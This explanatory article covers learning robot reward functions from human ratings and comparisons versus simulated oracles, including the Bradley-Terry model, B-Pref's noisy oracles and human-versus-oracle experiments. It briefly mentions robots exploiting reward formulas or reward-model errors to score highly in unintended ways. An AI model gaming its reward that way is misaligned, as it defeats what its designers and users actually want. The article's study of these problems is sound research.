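# Human feedback and simulated oracles in learning reward functions for robots

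## What does it mean to learn a reward function from a person or from a simulated oracle?

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to a robot's behaviour, higher for better. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries out movements and gradually changes them to raise this number. Usually an engineer writes the reward function by hand. In reward learning, a program instead estimates it from the feedback of a human rater, who watches the robot's attempts and either grades them or says which of two is better. Researchers often replace the rater with a simulated oracle, a program that computes its answers from a reward function the researchers wrote and hide from the learning program. (Some call it a computer expert, a scripted teacher or a synthetic oracle.) Several well-known results depend partly or wholly on feedback from oracles, so it matters whether people give the same kind of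 feedback.

### A robot arm and its reward function

Olsthoorn's (2017) master's thesis from Delft, *Segmented active reward learning*, uses a simple task. A simulated arm with two degrees of freedom must move its tip from a starting position to a goal, passing through a given point at a given moment on the way. The arm's policy, the rule it uses to choose its movements, is here a list of adjustable numbers that set the shape of the path. A rollout is one complete attempt, its trajectory is the recorded movement, and its return is the total reward it earns.

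An obvious reward function for this task is minus the distance between the tip and the point at the set moment. A rollout that misses by three centimetres scores −0.03 (in metres), and a perfect crossing scores 0. But this formula ignores everything else, including the path the tip takes. In Olsthoorn's opening illustration, the tip crosses the point precisely but takes a long and pointless detour first, because the reward function is too simple. The engineer could add a penalty for distance travelled, but would then have to decide how much detour a centimetre of accuracy is worth. To find a good weight for this penalty, the engineer has to train the arm, look at the result, change the weight and train again.

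For harder tasks it may not even be clear what to put in the formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) found no reliable measure of success for grasping. The longer journal version, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues), adds that engineers have devised many formulas for how stable a grasp is, but the grasps these formulas favour do worse than grasps that people taught by guiding the robot by hand. A robot can also exploit a formula by finding a way to score highly that the designer never intended. Formulas also need measurements, and *Interactive Robot Task Learning* (Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues) notes that these may require external cameras, which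 hardly suit a private home.

People can often recognise a good attempt at a task even when they could not write a reward function for it. They may not be able to demonstrate the task either (Daniel and colleagues mention throwing a basketball), but judging an attempt takes less skill than performing the task.

### The learning loop

Asking a person to judge every attempt would take far too long, so the learner builds a reward model, its own estimate of the reward function, and uses it to score most attempts. Olsthoorn's arm, which follows the method of Daniel and colleagues, goes through the following steps.

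1. The arm performs a small batch of rollouts, five new ones per round, each with some random variation added to the policy's numbers.
2. A selection rule looks for a rollout that would teach the reward model something. If it finds one, the rater sees a plot of that path and gives it a grade. One such request is a query.
3. The program refits the reward model to all the grades so far and looks for another rollout worth showing. When none is left, it moves on.
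4. The reward model scores every rollout in the batch, including those the rater never saw, and the policy shifts towards the variations that scored well. The next round starts from there.

The shift in the last step is a weighted average. The program rescales the scores so that the worst rollout in the batch has 0 and the best has 1, multiplies them by 10, and weights each variation by the exponential of the result. A rollout halfway between worst and best therefore gets about 1/150 of the weight of the best one. Because of the rescaling, adding a constant to all the scores or doubling them doesn't change the weights. The arm can therefore learn properly from a reward model that is wrong about the absolute level of reward, as long as the relative differences are right.

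Christiano and colleagues run the same loop with neural networks on simulated robots and video games. Their raters compare one- to two-second clips, called segments, while the robot keeps practising and a third process keeps refitting the reward model. The feedback covers less than 1% of the robot's experience.

The rater has to keep giving feedback as the policy trains, because the reward model and the policy depend on each other. Early rollouts are mostly bad, so a reward model fitted only to them has no examples of good behaviour and scores it unreliably. As the policy improves, it produces movements unlike any the rater has judged. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training stopped the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model.

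### Ratings and the Gaussian process

A rating is a grade for one rollout or segment. Daniel et al. and Olsthoorn turn a few ratings into a reward model using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value for a new case from its similarity to known cases and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

The method does not compare raw trajectories, which contain too many numbers. It compares a few features of them. For the arm, Olsthoorn cuts the movement into four equal stretches of time and takes the tip's average horizontal and vertical position in each, which makes eight features. None of them mentions the point to be crossed, so the arm has to find out from the ratings where it is and when it matters. The model treats each rating as the value of an unknown function of the features plus some random rating noise. A second function, the kernel $k$, states how similar two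 rollouts are: it is largest for identical features and falls towards zero as they move apart. For a new rollout with features $\phi_*$, the predicted reward and its variance are

$$\mu_* = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} R, \qquad v_* = k(\phi_*,\phi_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*,$$

where $R$ lists the ratings so far, $K$ holds the similarities among the rated rollouts, $k_*$ holds their similarities to the new one, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the rating noise and $I$ is the identity matrix.

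Suppose the rater has scored only one rollout and gave it a 2. The model's starting guess is 0 with a variance of 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. For a new rollout with similarity 0.9 to the rated one, the prediction is 0.9 ÷ 1.25 × 2 = 1.44, with a standard deviation of about 0.59. For one with similarity 0.1, the prediction is 0.16 and the standard deviation is 1.00, almost unchanged from before the rating. The model therefore extends a rating to similar movements and stays close to its starting guess for dissimilar ones.

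The fitting procedure also estimates the noise level and how strongly each feature affects the rating. This is how the model can learn that only one stretch of the arm's movement matters.

The uncertainty makes it possible to ask the rater for fewer grades. In one version, Daniel and colleagues show the rater a rollout only if the uncertainty about its reward is large compared with the estimated rating noise, since otherwise another grade would mostly add noise. In another, the program calculates how far the policy would move if the rater gave a grade one standard deviation above the prediction, and how far it would move if the grade were one standard deviation below. It requests a grade only if at least one of these would change the policy substantially.

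### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

To give ratings, a person has to keep a scale in mind. Hindemith and colleagues list the problems this can cause: different people use different scales, early examples anchor later grades, and a person's scale drifts over time. A comparison needs no scale because the person only states which of two segments is better. But it gives the reward model no number to fit, so the learning method has to specify how "A is better than B" relates to the rewards of A and B.

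The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers segment A to segment B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\exp(\text{sum of rewards in } A)}{\exp(\text{sum of rewards in } A) + \exp(\text{sum of rewards in } B)}$$

Suppose the reward model assigns a total reward of −1 to segment A of the arm's movement and −2 to segment B. The exponentials of these totals are 0.368 and 0.135, so the model predicts that the rater will pick A with a probability of 0.368 ÷ 0.503, or 73%. Equal totals would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

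Fitting the model means adjusting the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A. If the rater picks B, it is 1.31, and the fit raises the reward for what happened in B and lowers the reward for what happened in A. An answer of "equally good" counts half for each side, and Christiano and colleagues discard pairs that the rater cannot compare. They also assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. Under that assumption no prediction can exceed 95%, so one careless answer distorts the fit less.

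The formula uses only the gap between the two totals, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction at 73%. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out, comparisons can therefore fix rewards only relative to one another, and the zero is a convention. The choice of zero doesn't affect the arm's policy update. Doubling both totals, however, doubles the gap and raises the prediction from 73% to 88%, so the scale of the fitted rewards also reflects how predictable the rater's choices are. A large gap may mean that A is much better than B, or only that the rater chooses consistently.

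The formula is still standard. *RENEW* (2026), which uses preferences to repair a robot's learned model of its surroundings, starts from it, written as a logistic function of the reward difference. There is less agreement on how literally to take the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a deliberately minimal description that does not imply human values really are single numbers. On that reading, the fitted reward stands for whatever the rater was attending to in the clips shown, and it is not guaranteed to hold for very different behaviour.

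### Why researchers use a simulated oracle

An oracle contains a reward function that the experimenter has declared to be the true reward. For the arm, Olsthoorn uses the negative of the distance to the point at the set moment. When asked for a rating, the oracle returns this number with some random noise added to imitate human error. When asked for a comparison, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, an oracle adds up the true reward over each segment (the partial return) and picks the segment with the higher sum.

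Olsthoorn uses a simulated oracle mainly because nobody can measure what a human rater really intends. If the arm learns from a person and the reward model has an odd shape, the experimenter can't tell whether the model is wrong or the person wanted that. With an oracle, the experimenter can compare the learned reward with the true one and measure the error. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give the same reason in *B-Pref*, a set of standard tests for learning from comparisons, and add that an oracle is faster because it answers at once. The contractors in the study by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison, which came to between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per experiment. Results also vary by chance from run to run, so one run proves little. With the oracle, Olsthoorn could repeat the arm task twenty times and report averages.

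An oracle requires a task whose reward someone can write down, but reward learning is meant for tasks where nobody can, and repeating an experiment does not remove this mismatch. In the arm task, for example, the true reward depends on a single moment of the movement. Ignoring noise, an oracle built on that reward gives a perfect score to a rollout that hits the point after a long detour, while a person would probably mark it down. Lee and colleagues raise a different concern. They argue that an oracle that always picks the segment with the higher total reward is an unrealistic stand-in for people, who make mistakes.

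### Consistency, informativeness and agreement with the true reward

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, separately defines several qualities of good feedback. It uses "precision" to mean that the same behaviour gets the same judgement each time. One can measure it by showing the same rollout to one rater again, or to several raters, and looking at the spread of their judgements. The survey discusses agreement with the true reward as freedom from bias, meaning that the feedback has no systematic error. Measuring this requires a reference to compare the answers with. Informativeness is how much an answer reveals about the reward function the learner is trying to recover.

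Suppose the true reward of a rollout of the arm corresponds to a grade of 7. One rater sees it on three occasions and gives it 6, 8 and 7. These grades are inconsistent but right on average, and a Gaussian process handles them well because its noise term describes random scatter. A second rater dislikes the detour and gives the rollout a 4 every time. This rater is perfectly consistent, but more of their ratings will only reduce the reward model's uncertainty about a value that differs from the true reward. A third rater is also perfectly consistent but gives every rollout a 5, so the arm gets no information about where to go.

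The second rater's 4 is three points off the true reward, but whether it is a mistake is debatable. The reward formula left out the detour, and an owner who wanted an efficient arm would agree with the rater. Metz and colleagues caution that a true reward may not exist where people judge by taste, in which case there is no correct value to compare the feedback with.

An oracle without noise has the first two properties by construction. It computes its answers from the true reward, so it gives the same answer to a query every time, and that answer matches the reward. The answer can still be uninformative. If the learner asks about the last two seconds of the arm's movement, after the crossing, the oracle returns zero whatever the arm does. The first few such answers suggest that this stretch does not matter, and further queries about it are wasted.

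## How is a simulated oracle built, and what can be measured with it?

Every simulated oracle needs a way to determine the correct answer. Most designs use the true reward, but they differ in how they turn it into feedback and how much error they deliberately add.

### Perfect comparisons and noisy grades

The simplest oracle picks the segment with the larger partial return:

$$\text{pick } A \text{ if } \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t^A > \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t^B, \text{ otherwise pick } B,$$

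where $r_t^A$ is the true reward at step $t$ of segment A and $H$ is the number of steps. Take two segments of three steps each, with rewards of (3, 1, 0) for A and (0, 1, 2) for B. The sums are 4 and 3, so the oracle picks A. It would give the same answer if A's sum were 3.001 or 300. The learner finds out which segment is better but never by how much.

An oracle that gives ratings does convey the margin. The simulated experts of Daniel and colleagues and of Olsthoorn add Gaussian noise with a mean of zero to the true reward. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the ratings of A scatter around 4, and about two thirds lie between 3 and 5. These errors average out, so the mean of four ratings of the same segment is typically off by half as much as a single rating.

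Grades and comparisons are closely related. If an oracle compares A and B by giving each a noisy grade of this kind and picking the higher one, it picks A 76% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives 73% for the same gap between A and B.

*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a method for learning from grades, uses a coarser oracle that compares a segment's total true reward with fixed boundaries and returns the corresponding grade. With boundaries at 1.5 and 3.5, for example, A would be "good" and B "medium", and a segment with a total of 2 would also be "medium".

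### The B-Pref oracle

For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues start with the perfect comparison and add five ways to deviate from it. Their program follows these steps for each query.

1. It discards the query if both segments have a total reward below a skip threshold, $\delta_{\text{skip}}$. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
2. It answers "equally good" if the two totals differ by less than a second threshold, $\delta_{\text{equal}}$.
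3. Otherwise it draws an answer at random, using the formula below.
4. With probability $\epsilon$ it reverses that answer, as a person does who presses the wrong key.

The formula in step 3 is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^A\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^A\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^B\right)}.$$

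This is the Bradley-Terry model with two extra parameters. The rationality constant $\beta$ controls randomness. At $\beta = 0$ the oracle chooses either segment with equal probability, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity it becomes the perfect comparer. The discount factor $\gamma$ controls short-sightedness. The last step of a segment has weight 1, the step before it $\gamma$, the one before that $\gamma^2$, and so on. A low $\gamma$ therefore imitates a person who mostly remembers how the segment ended.

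For the two segments above, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$ give a probability of 0.73 that the oracle picks A. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the three steps have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. A's total becomes 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25 and B's becomes 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5, so the probability drops to 0.22. The oracle now usually picks B, which has less true reward, because A earned most of its reward early. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the oracle's choice has a 10% chance of being reversed, the probability of picking A is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.68. A skip threshold of 5 would discard this query, and an equality threshold of 2 would make it a tie.

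Randomness and mistakes both produce wrong answers, but randomness does so mainly when the two segments have similar total rewards. With $\beta = 1$, the oracle is wrong 27% of the time when the totals differ by 1, and only 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5. A mistake rate of 10% applies equally to both pairs, so it also adds wrong answers where one segment is obviously better.

The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the task's rewards. If an engineer multiplies all the rewards by ten, an oracle with $\beta = 1$ behaves as one with $\beta = 10$ did before. Lee and colleagues adjusted the two thresholds for this scale by setting each to 10% of what the current policy earns in an average segment. If the policy earns 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps, a segment of 50 steps earns 30 on average and each threshold is 3. But they kept $\beta$ at 1 on every task, so their random oracle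 makes more errors on tasks where the differences in reward are small.

Their standard test uses the perfect oracle and five others, each with a single change: $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, skipping, or ties. Even $\gamma = 0.9$ makes the oracle quite short-sighted, because the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the weight.

### Normalised return and the effect of each error

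To compare results across tasks, Lee and colleagues divide by what the robot could have achieved without any need for feedback:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average true return after learning from feedback}}{\text{average true return after learning from the true reward}}$$

A value of 1 means the robot did as well with the oracle's answers as with the reward function itself. For tasks with a robot arm, the measure is the success rate.

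PrefPPO and PEBBLE were tested on four simulated tasks: walking with a two-legged robot (Walker), walking with a four-legged robot (Quadruped), pressing a button with an arm, and sweeping an object into place with an arm. PrefPPO, an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues, learns only from the robot's recent experience. PEBBLE keeps all past experience and rescores it whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, especially those with the arm. Both algorithms had the same initial exploration phase and the same rule for selecting queries, so the advantage probably comes from how PEBBLE trains the policy.

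Wrong answers hurt learning the most. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the perfect oracle and from those that skipped queries or declared ties, but often did poorly when the oracle was random or made mistakes. On Quadruped, they learned better from oracles that skipped queries or declared ties than from the perfect oracle. Ties probably helped because the perfect oracle must choose between two segments even when they are nearly equal, and the reward model then treats a trivial difference as a clear preference.

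Lee and colleagues plotted these results. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran PEBBLE against most of the same oracles and reported the scores as numbers in *RIME*, which presents a method for learning from unreliable comparisons. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over runs, using true return for the walking tasks and percentage of successes for the arm tasks (Hammer is also an arm task).

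| Oracle | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 ± 44 | 620 ± 194 | 100 ± 0 | 37 ± 45 |
| Declares ties | 931 ± 18 | 743 ± 107 | 100 ± 0 | 53 ± 34 |
| Skips queries | 904 ± 27 | 776 ± 66 | 100 ± 0 | 55 ± 34 |
| Short-sighted | 763 ± 166 | 623 ± 200 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 48 ± 40 |
| 30% mistakes | 431 ± 157 | 125 ± 38 | 22 ± 14 | 9 ± 5 |

Performance collapsed in the last row, even though Cheng and colleagues allowed two to four times as many queries there as at error rates below 20%. With 10% of answers wrong, the error rate used in B-Pref, PEBBLE still reached 749 on Walker and 93% on Button Press. Cheng and colleagues cite B-Pref for the claim that 10% of wrong answers can dramatically degrade performance, but their own results for these two tasks show a smaller loss.

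The evidence on short-sightedness is weaker. Short-sightedness seems to hurt PEBBLE on Walker but not on Quadruped. MRN, a related algorithm, dropped more on Quadruped (from 683 to 526) than on Walker (from 914 to 882). With five runs per figure and standard deviations of around 200 on Quadruped, this pattern could easily be chance.

Three variants of PEBBLE designed to need fewer answers were more vulnerable to wrong ones than PEBBLE itself. Averaged over five error rates on Walker, PEBBLE scored 692, RUNE 584, MRN 537 and SURF 211. SURF uses the reward model's own predictions as additional answers, which may multiply the effect of a wrong answer.

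Christiano and colleagues corrected for mistaken answers by assuming that 10% of answers are random, but this correction hardly helped. Lee and colleagues found that it brought only marginal gains when 10% of answers were mistaken. With 30% mistaken, Cheng and colleagues reported a score of 425 on Walker with the correction and 431 without it.

RIME averaged 838 over the five error rates. It ignores answers that are implausible under the reward model, except the most implausible ones, which it reverses. This works very well against an oracle whose only fault is to reverse correct answers, but it is less clear that it would suit a person whose surprising answers are sincere. Cheng and colleagues call for research on how human errors differ from the errors that B-Pref simulates.

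### An oracle with a list of correct actions

An oracle doesn't need a reward function if it knows the right action in every situation. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) built such an oracle for tiny versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. A person marked the best action in each state by hand, and the oracle used these marks to label the learner's actions "right" or "wrong". Two numbers control the oracle: the probability $L$ that it responds to an action, and the probability $C$ that its label is correct. Griffith and colleagues call $C$ consistency, but it measures accuracy, since an oracle with $C = 0$ would always be wrong yet never contradict itself.

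Their algorithm, Advise, uses $C$ directly. If an action has received $\Delta$ more "right" than "wrong" labels, the probability that it is a good action is

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

With $C = 0.8$, two surplus "right" labels raise this probability to 0.94. With $C = 0.55$, two raise it only to 0.60, and 14 are needed to reach 0.94.

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with reward shaping, which converts each label into bonus or penalty points. They measured the improvement over learning without feedback as a fraction of the highest possible reward. With a correct label after every action, Advise gained 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, while reward shaping gained 0.54 and 0.11. When the oracle labelled half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise still did better than reward shaping on Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but worse on Pac-Man (0.13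 against 0.17). According to the 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Cederborg and colleagues validated the approach with human trainers in 2015.

In these tests Advise used the oracle's true $C$, which nobody would know for a person. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) instead estimated each trainer's reliability during learning, using eight simulated trainers with values of $C$ from 0.2 to 0.9. This worked better than assuming 0.8 for all of them. A trainer with $C = 0.5$ gives no information, but one who is always wrong turned out to be as helpful as one who is always right once the learner detects this, because it can reverse the labels.

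Marking every state by hand is feasible only in very small games. For larger tasks, researchers can use a trained policy as the reference. The oracle in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) compares the learner's action with that of a reference policy. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) trains such a policy first, then adjusts how often the oracle answers and how often its answers are random.

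### Yes/no labels and recent oracles

B-Pref's errors apply to comparisons, but some robots learn from labels on single segments. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapts the errors to such labels. Its oracle imitates 30 users who want different things from simulated walking robots. The oracle scores each segment from 0 to 1 on three qualities, which for two of the robots are energy efficiency, stability and regularity of gait. It then averages the three scores using the user's own weights and labels the segment "good" if the average $S$ exceeds 0.5, otherwise "bad".

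The oracle compares the segment's score $S$ with a threshold of 0.5 instead of with a second segment's score. To simulate random error, it answers "good" with probability $1/(1+\exp(-\beta(S - 0.5)))$. The short-sighted version gives later steps more weight when it scores the segment. A mistake swaps "good" and "bad", and a score close to the threshold counts as a tie, which the oracle labels one half. The oracle also skips labels at random, whereas in B-Pref it skips queries where both segments are poor, so the gaps in B-Pref's data depend on the robot's behaviour.

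Kim and colleagues pick one of the five errors at random for each label. This alters 16% of the labels in their lighter setting and 28% in their heavier one. The lighter setting uses $\beta = 1$, as B-Pref does, but here the score is never more than 0.5 away from the threshold, so even a segment with a perfect score of 1 gets the label "good" only 62% of the time when the random error applies. This error therefore reverses between 38% and 50% of the labels it is applied to. Since it is applied to a fifth of all labels, it accounts for about half or more of the alterations in the lighter setting. The heavier setting lowers $\beta$ to 0.5, which reduces a perfect segment's chance of being labeled "good" under this error to 56%.

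Other recent papers use simpler oracles. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, generate comparisons by applying the plain Bradley-Terry model to a reward hidden from the learner. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) varies the share of wrong labels from 0 to 20% and reports that some existing methods lose up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets, while its own method stays stable. B-Pref already includes every kind of error found in these oracles.

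### What an oracle makes measurable

With an oracle, an experimenter can check the reward model separately from the policy. If a robot performs badly, the cause may be a wrong reward model or failed policy training. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) separately reports how well a method reconstructs the true reward and how well an agent learns from the reconstruction.

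A reward model fitted to comparisons can be tested by counting how many new pairs it puts in the right order. Subtracting the learned reward from the true one is not a fair measure of error, because comparisons do not fix the zero of the reward scale. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the true reward to label every pair from sets of up to 324 trajectories, and keeps further trajectories aside for testing. A person would take 44 to 73 hours to label the 52,326 pairs in the largest set, at the three to five seconds per comparison that the contractors of Christiano and colleagues needed for short clips.

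An oracle also makes it easy to repeat an experiment many times. Griffith and colleagues averaged 500 runs for each learning curve. Lee and colleagues used ten runs per condition and reported the mean of the middle half, so that a single lucky or failed run had little influence. With only a few runs, chance still matters. On Hammer, PEBBLE's 37% success rate with the perfect oracle has a standard error of about 20 points over five runs. Its rise to 55% when the oracle skips queries is therefore very weak evidence of a real improvement.

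An experimenter can also measure how much additional queries help by repeating the training with different numbers of answers. Christiano and colleagues did this on Atari games with 350, 700 and 1,400 answers from an oracle. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, RIME scored 806 on Walker with 500 queries and an error rate of 20%. With an error rate of 30% it scored 493, and doubling the queries raised that only to 741, still below the score at 20%.

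The same approach shows which queries are most useful. On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE learned more when it queried pairs for which its reward model was uncertain than when it chose pairs at random. It did so with fewer clear preferences, because the oracle labeled more of these pairs as ties. Changing how the queries were spread over training made little difference.

### One function as both teacher and yardstick

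In B-Pref, the function that produces the feedback also scores the trained policy. Dong and colleagues use their hidden reward in the same two ways, and Kim and colleagues score the policy for each of their 30 simulated users with the function that generated that user's labels. A high result in such a test shows that the learner recovered the function from the feedback, but not that the function describes behaviour anyone wants.

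This matters most when an experiment compares an oracle with people. An experimenter might score the arm only by its distance to the point, while the owner who teaches it dislikes detours. If the arm learns to take a short path and misses the point by a centimetre, it scores worse even though it did what its teacher wanted. Any difference between the person's wishes and the formula then counts as a failure of human feedback.

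The errors in B-Pref make the oracle's criterion differ only slightly from the one used for evaluation. The short-sighted oracle compares segments by a discounted sum of rewards, while the evaluation uses the full sum. The random and mistaken oracles keep the evaluation's criterion, because their most likely answer is always the segment with more true reward as long as $\beta$ is above 0 and the mistake rate is below 50%. If the learner asked them the same question often enough and took the majority answer, it would recover the perfect oracle's answer.

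The oracle may also be built on the same assumptions as the learner. When an oracle draws its answers from the Bradley-Terry model and the learner fits that same model, the learner already has the correct form of model for how the answers are generated. An experimenter can make the test harder by breaking this match. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, the true reward depends on earlier events in the trajectory, which a person watching would know about but the robot's current state does not include. A reward model that takes only the current state as input cannot represent such a reward, however many answers it is trained on.

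Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues accept synthetic feedback for evaluating some aspects of reward learning. Whether the results carry over to people must be tested separately. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues found that the usual oracle is a good proxy for a crowd of human raters only under some circumstances.

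## Do human ratings teach a robot as well as a computer expert's ratings?

Daniel and colleagues (2014) and Olsthoorn (2017) each ran the same learning method with an oracle's ratings and with a person's. In the 2014 study, the robot learned about as well from the person as from the oracle. Olsthoorn concluded that the person was the better teacher on a simple task. In both studies, however, the researchers gave the human ratings themselves, and Olsthoorn reports only one human-rated run per condition.

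### The five-link arm

Daniel and colleagues simulated a flat arm with five links, whose tip had to reach a target. The policy consisted of 100 numbers, 20 for each joint. The true reward was

$$R = 1000 - 100\,d,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the tip and the target. The oracle added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20, which amounts to misjudging the distance by 0.2 units. The human rater gave grades by choosing a point on a vertical bar on the screen.

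Daniel and colleagues made the task harder by giving the reward model the five joint angles instead of the tip's position. The model then had to learn from the ratings both how the angles determine the tip's position and where the target was.

They plotted the reward and the number of ratings over about 800 rollouts and found that the robot learned similarly from both teachers. On this basis, they used the oracle in place of a person in simulation, where they ran most settings ten times. Several of their other results come from such simulations, including a comparison of ratings and demonstrations on a task where the arm had to pass through a point. The best policy scored 999 with 20 ratings and 984 with 20 imperfect demonstrations.

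The comparison between the human and the oracle is less precise than these figures. Daniel and colleagues do not report the size of the difference between the two learning curves or a significance test. In the journal version, they state that the human experts were the paper's authors, who knew the formula their ratings replaced.

Similar learning curves also don't show that the ratings were similar. The policy update adjusts to the scale of the rewards, so a rater who spreads grades over a wider range can produce the same policy, and the reward model averages out some of the noise. The result shows that the human ratings were good enough for this learner on this task, but not that human errors resemble Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20.

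### How the program decides when to ask

The number of ratings depends on the program as well as the rater. In the 2014 method, the program first nominates a rollout. One of the rules that Daniel and colleagues tried, and the one they used for grasping, picks the rollout with the highest probability of beating the best one rated so far:

$$\text{probability of improvement} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - R_{\text{best}} - \xi}{\sigma}\right).$$

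Here $\mu$ is the predicted reward, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, $R_{\text{best}}$ is the reward of the best rated rollout, and $\xi$ is a margin set by hand. $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

Suppose the best rated rollout has a reward of 900 and the margin is 0. The program predicts a reward of 880 for rollout A, with a standard deviation of 20, and 850 for rollout B, with a standard deviation of 100. A has a 16% chance of beating 900 and B has a 31% chance, so the program nominates B even though its predicted reward is lower.

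If the rater has already graded the nominated rollout, the program requests no more ratings until the next batch. Otherwise, it requests a rating only if the ratio of uncertainty to estimated rating noise exceeds a threshold. With an estimated noise of 20, the ratio is 5 for B and 1 for A, so at a threshold of 1.3 the program would request a rating for B but not for A.

Raising the threshold from 1.3 to 1.5 cut the number of queries by about half, with a moderate effect on performance. Learning failed when the threshold was ten times as high. Because the program estimates noise from the ratings, it tends to query an erratic rater less often at the same threshold. A low query count therefore doesn't prove that the rater's answers were especially useful.

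The 2015 article added the rule of requesting a rating only when it would change the policy. On the five-link arm, requests under this rule stopped after about 400 rollouts, when the policy had settled, but they continued under the older rule. On a simulated pendulum swing-up task, the newer rule required less than half as many ratings as the older one. Olsthoorn used a version of the newer rule.

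### Grasping with a real robot hand

Daniel and colleagues also taught a real five-fingered hand, mounted on a robot arm, to pick up a small cardboard box filled with metal bars. The policy controlled the hand's 15 joints. The robot had no camera and no information about the object, so the reward model used only the forces at the fingertips. A human rater graded grasps from −1000 to 1000.

Each trial had ten rounds of 15 rollouts. The robot learned a good grasp in all three trials, using 6 ratings in the first, 12 in the second and 27 in the third. In the third trial, a thumb joint failed after about 80 rollouts. The robot could no longer perform the grasp it had learned, and the program requested more ratings as the hand tried new grasps.

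Olsthoorn writes in a thesis that this experiment took the expert "roughly 1000 evaluations" and concludes that real applications are still far away. That figure is wrong, because the rater gave 45 ratings across the three trials and the robot made only 450 attempts in total.

The ratings also transferred to another object. Daniel and colleagues gave the reward model the data from the first trial and let the robot practise on a wooden pestle without further feedback. The robot learned to grasp the pestle reliably, so six ratings of box grasps were enough for both objects. However, Daniel and colleagues ran this test only once.

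For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple reward function that rewarded the robot for reaching a certain total force across its fingers. With this formula, the robot picked up the box reliably in two trials and in 10 of the last 15 attempts in the third, but unlike the robot trained on human ratings, it did not keep the box in its original orientation. This shows that a person can convey a goal that is hard to express with the available measurements. However, it is not a comparison between human and oracle ratings, because the formula left out orientation, which the researchers counted as part of success.

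In a second experiment with a real robot, the arm learned to swing a pendulum upright in all three trials, with about eight human ratings per trial. Again, no run on the same robot used ratings from an oracle.

### Olsthoorn's test with one target

Olsthoorn's numerical comparison uses the two-jointed arm whose tip must cross a via-point, a given position at a given moment. The oracle taught the arm in 20 runs for each version of the method, and Olsthoorn taught it once with each version.

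In one version, the rater grades a whole rollout and a single Gaussian process predicts its reward. In the other, the rater grades one of four equal stretches of the movement. Each stretch has its own Gaussian process, and the program adds the four predictions. The table gives the final distance from the via-point, with standard deviations for the repeated runs.

| Feedback | Runs | Miss (cm) | Queries |
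|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle rates whole rollouts | 20 | 1.5 ± 1.21 | 20.5 ± 3.8 |
| Human rates whole rollouts | 1 | 0.9 | 25 |
| Oracle rates segments | 20 | 2.3 ± 2.08 | 40.4 ± 3.5 |
| Human rates segments | 1 | 0.68 | 42 |
| Programmed reward for every rollout | 20 | 0.075 ± 0.049 | none |

With ordinary reinforcement learning (the last row), the arm came at least nine times closer to the via-point than with any kind of rating. The arm could therefore learn the task very precisely from the formula. Most of the error in the oracle's runs came from estimating the formula from a few noisy grades and rough features.

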